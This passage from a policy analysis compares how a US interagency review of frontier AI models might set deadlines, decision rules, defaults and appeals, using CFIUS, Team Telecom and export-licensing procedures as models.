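The 2026 order gives the NSA the central role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as letting the NSA Director both set the threshold for a covered model and decide which models pass it. If the Director sets the threshold badly, nobody outside the agency is in a position to notice. ControlAI also advises against putting a regulator in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because legal limits on how those bodies deal with Americans would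 hinder the regulator's work.

An agency can contribute to a review without having to sign off on it. The 2024 bill named eight bodies for the Under Secretary to work with, including the NSA and the Department of Health and Human Services, and each would have lent at least one employee for a year or more. The Under Secretary could have chosen which to involve in each review. The eight bodies belong to only five departments, so five sign-offs could be enough even if a committee ran the review.

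### What starts the clock

Starting the review clock at filing encourages incomplete applications, but starting it only when an application is found complete, as in Team Telecom, lets the agencies delay the start. The 2024 bill also allowed this delay, because its 90 days began when the Under Secretary accepted the notice and it set no deadline for acceptance. The rules could give the lead agency three working days to list what is missing, and treat the application as complete if the agency doesn't respond in that time.

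The developer also has to decide when to submit. If it submits a nearly finished model, the testers can examine something close to what the public will use, but every day of review delays the launch. Much of the review of an early version can overlap with the developer's own testing, but the results may no longer hold at release.

### One set of tests or several

If three agencies each spend 12 days testing a model, one after another, they need 36 days and miss a 30-day deadline. They could work at the same time, but the developer would have to support three teams, which might ask similar questions. A shared set of tests avoids this, but if the tests miss a danger, every agency misses it. A reasonable compromise would be for each agency to add its own tests to a common set before any model arrives, and for one team to run them all and give every agency the full results.

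The proposals differ on who should run the tests:

- Under the 2024 bill, the developer would run an evaluation that the government had designed, and officials would grade the results.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft House bill, would place government evaluators inside the companies.
- The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent verification organizations.
- The Federation of American Scientists would use federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

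The federation's main argument is that these research centers do not depend on developers for money. But they work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they could resist pressure from OpenAI more easily than from the NSA. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would add time, and it would leave the final decision with the agencies.

Outside auditing may arrive before any of these bills passes. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire safety auditors by the end of the month. Auditors have a reason to please the developers who hire them, but this is less of a problem if government staff can repeat some of the tests.

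### Four decision rules

| Rule | Existing example | What one objecting agency can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member can hold | CFIUS, up to day 45 | keep the case open | many safe models wait |
| Consensus, then a vote | Team Telecom | argue, and then lose the vote | the majority can overrule the only expert |
| One decider after consultation | the NSA's threshold for covered models | give its opinion | the decider can ignore good advice or give in to pressure |
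| Lead agency, with silence counted as consent | export licensing | object by a deadline, then appeal | a busy agency can miss its chance to object |

Letting any agency hold a model makes sense if one agency may know something the others cannot check. But under the earlier error model, this rule could stop most safe models when nine agencies take part. A 45-day delay like the one in CFIUS would also be longer than the whole review under the 2026 order. An AI review could instead let each agency hold a model once, for perhaps five days, if it gives written reasons.

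If departments vote when they cannot reach consensus, they avoid a stalemate, but the majority can overrule the one department that understands the danger. For example, Health and Human Services could be outvoted on whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Requiring the majority to answer the objection in writing would at least show whether they had understood it.

A single decider is faster, and everyone knows whom to blame. The decider is also the obvious target for pressure from a company or the White House. Recording each agency's advice would make it riskier for the decider to give in, though it would not remove the pressure.

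### How export licensing treats silence

Export licensing gives one agency the lead and the others a right of appeal. A company that wants to sell sensitive technology abroad applies to the Commerce Department, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. President Clinton set this procedure in Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995).

Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If it recommends denial, it must give its reasons and cite the law and regulation it relies on. A department that misses the deadline, or objects without giving a legal basis, "shall be deemed to have no objection" to Commerce's decision. Commerce can still refuse a licence even if no department objects.

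If the departments disagree, the dispute moves up through three levels before it reaches the President.

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| The other departments make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| The chair of a staff-level committee decides the dispute | 14 | 53 |
| A department appeals | 5 | 58 |
| Assistant secretaries decide by majority vote | 11 | 69 |
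| A dissenting department appeals | 5 | 74 |
| Department heads decide by majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| A dissenting department appeals to the President | 5 | 90 |

A Senate-confirmed official has to sign a department's first appeal, and the head of the department has to sign any later ones. If nobody appeals in time, the last decision stands. A department can therefore take a serious objection to the President, but its staff cannot keep a case open on their own.

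The deadlines exclude time the applicant takes to supply missing information, time spent on some checks on the foreign buyer, and any delay the applicant agrees to. Such a delay can include time to negotiate conditions after Commerce has said it intends to refuse, according to *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the current rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs the system. An applicant facing refusal can hardly decline that delay. According to the Bureau's *Operating Committee (OC)*, the staff-level chair decides within 14 days "on average", so some decisions presumably come later than the order allows.

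The silence rule would suit an AI review, but with nine agencies, at least one could often be late. The review would then finish on time without that agency's opinion, which could be worse than a delay if no other agency understood the danger.

An AI review could not copy the appeals unchanged, because they take up to 51 days after the departments' deadline, which is far too long for a 30-day review. A single meeting of deputy secretaries could replace the first two levels of appeal, and the few remaining disputes could go to the President.

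### A 30-day schedule

Team Telecom's 210-day maximum would be too slow for the pace of AI releases in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and released Fable 5 on June 9, at most ten weeks later. GPT-5.6 was released publicly 30 days after that. A 210-day review of Fable 5 that began on June 9 would have ended on January 4, 2027. A developer that finished a major model every ten weeks would have a third successor ready to submit when the review of the first model ended.

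The table shows, in calendar days, how a 30-day review might work under a lead agency, with silence counted as consent. On day 14, the Energy Department asks the developer for new data on a biology test, and the developer takes six days to supply it.

| Step | No late request | Late request, clock keeps running | Late request, clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency accepts a complete submission | 1 | 1 | 1 |
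| Shared testing ends | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| New data arrive | | 20 | 20 |
| Agencies' positions due | 22 | 22 | 28 |
| Deputies meet, if any agency objects | 26 | 26 | 32 |
| Decision | 30 | 30 | 36 |

If the clock keeps running, Energy has two days to study the data before its position is due. It may object just to be safe, and the deputies would then have to discuss data that nobody has studied properly. The developer could also leave the agencies less time by answering slowly. If it took 12 days, the data would arrive on the day of the deputies' meeting.

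If the clock stops, Energy has eight days and the decision comes on day 36. One such pause does little harm, but if nine agencies each made a six-day request, one after another, the review would take 84 days, though the official figure would still be 30. If they all made their requests on the same day, the review would take 36 days.

The timing of the questions therefore matters more than whether the clock stops. Export licensing rules give departments ten days to say what is missing, but let them ask again if the answers raise new questions. An AI review could collect all the agencies' questions by day 7 and allow one later pause of up to a week, which would put the decision on day 37 at the latest. It could also publish the total number of calendar days, so that the statistics included pauses.

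### When time runs out

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants the developer to be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless the government identifies a law that lets it keep restricting the model. The 2024 bill came close to this because it barred the release only of models that the Under Secretary had prohibited. Rasser applies a similar rule to models already on the market, so that any order restricting one would lapse if the government missed its own deadlines.

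Release by default gives the agencies a strong reason to finish their reviews, but it can also let a dangerous model through because the testers are busy. Rasser puts the testing center's staff at about 30, and three developers might easily submit models in the same week.

Under a continued hold, a dangerous model is not released just because an agency misses its deadline. The MONITOR bill would require approval before release, so a developer that heard nothing would presumably have to keep waiting. But an agency can then block a model without explaining why, much as the security agencies left China Mobile's application undecided for years.

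Escalation makes a more senior official responsible for the delay. The End-User Review Committee, another interagency group in export control, has to vote on a proposal within 30 days unless all its members agree to wait. If there is no majority by the deadline at any stage, the matter moves up a level, according to regulations republished on CustomsMobile. But the senior officials need a deadline too. The President has 15 days to decide in CFIUS, but the 1995 export order sets no limit. If testers often ran late, escalation would also leave deputy secretaries reviewing models themselves.

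A review could use a different default for each situation. A developer could release a model that stays on its own servers if no agency has objected in writing by day 30, since it can still restrict the model later. If an agency does object in writing, the case could go to a senior official with five days to decide. For a model whose weights anyone could download, the hold on release could continue for a short fixed period, because a mistaken release could not be reversed.

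### Reasons and appeals

Applicants who are refused an export licence get fairly detailed reasons. Within five days of deciding to refuse a licence, Commerce must tell the applicant the legal basis and what changes might alter the decision. It must also give the specific considerations behind the decision, as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Anthropic, by contrast, said that the letter about Fable 5 gave no details of the concern.

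De Mooy would require written reasons for every outcome and limit the outcomes to five: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. The developer could appeal to a different government authority. De Mooy would also require public reporting of how many models the agencies reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (August 2026), five US senators asked for a public framework set out in law.

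The best argument for secrecy is that a full explanation might tell attackers how to get around a model's safeguards. That concern applies to the technical findings, but much less to a review's length or result. An agency could give the developer the details in confidence and publish a short summary.

A limited release also affects companies that have no part in the review. De Mooy reports that about 100 organizations had early access to models under the government's arrangements and that nobody had published how they qualified. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government to publish criteria. Without them, a company whose competitor gets early access has no good way to object.

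Appeals need to be quick as well. Under the 2024 bill, a developer could have asked for a second review and then appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, with 90 days for each. With the original review and two five-day notice periods, the whole process could have taken 280 days. A developer that skipped the second review might still have waited 185 days, and by then it would probably have had a newer model to sell.

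### Where the comparison with CFIUS breaks down

CFIUS reviews a particular buyer and a particular business. An AI model may have hundreds of millions of users, so the agencies have to assess what the most dangerous plausible user could do with it. They cannot assess each user's intentions the way the Director of National Intelligence assesses a foreign investor. Holding back a model may also achieve less than blocking a deal. Anthropic said other public models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's test. If so, removing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers.

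The terms of a deal are also fairly stable once the companies have signed, but a developer can change a model's safeguards or train it further after the tests, and users can connect it to new tools. Some bills try to deal with this. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the FRONTIER bill counts the computing power used in later "substantial" modifications as well as in the original training. But De Mooy points out that changes requiring little computing power can also make a model more capable. Reviewing every small update would overwhelm the agencies, so a law would need to specify which changes require new tests.

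A review before release therefore cannot catch every problem. Researchers may find a way around a model's safeguards months after launch, or within days, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review for such discoveries, which would check the specific claim and could lead to a temporary order. Full written findings would follow within 30 days. The government would also have options short of a shutdown, such as requiring a patch or limiting who can use the model. A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

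CFIUS can sometimes undo a mistake by having a buyer sell what it bought, though it cannot recover secrets the buyer has already learned. A developer can withdraw a model even faster if the model runs on the developer's own servers, and Anthropic did so within hours. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no agency can recover every copy. The case for a hold before release is therefore strongest for open models, which the August framework reportedly exempts.

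The effects of waiting are different too. A delayed deal mainly hurts the two companies, and perhaps their workers and lenders. A delayed model also keeps a useful tool from customers, including people who would use it to find and fix security flaws. But attackers have to wait as well, and defenders with early access can use the time. Cutting off a model after people depend on it is usually worse than delaying its release. One customer told a court that losing Fable 5 was threatening its survival. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that European politicians took the shutdown as a warning against relying on American technology. A short review on a known schedule would harm these customers much less than a sudden withdrawal, if it caught the problems that would otherwise have led to one.
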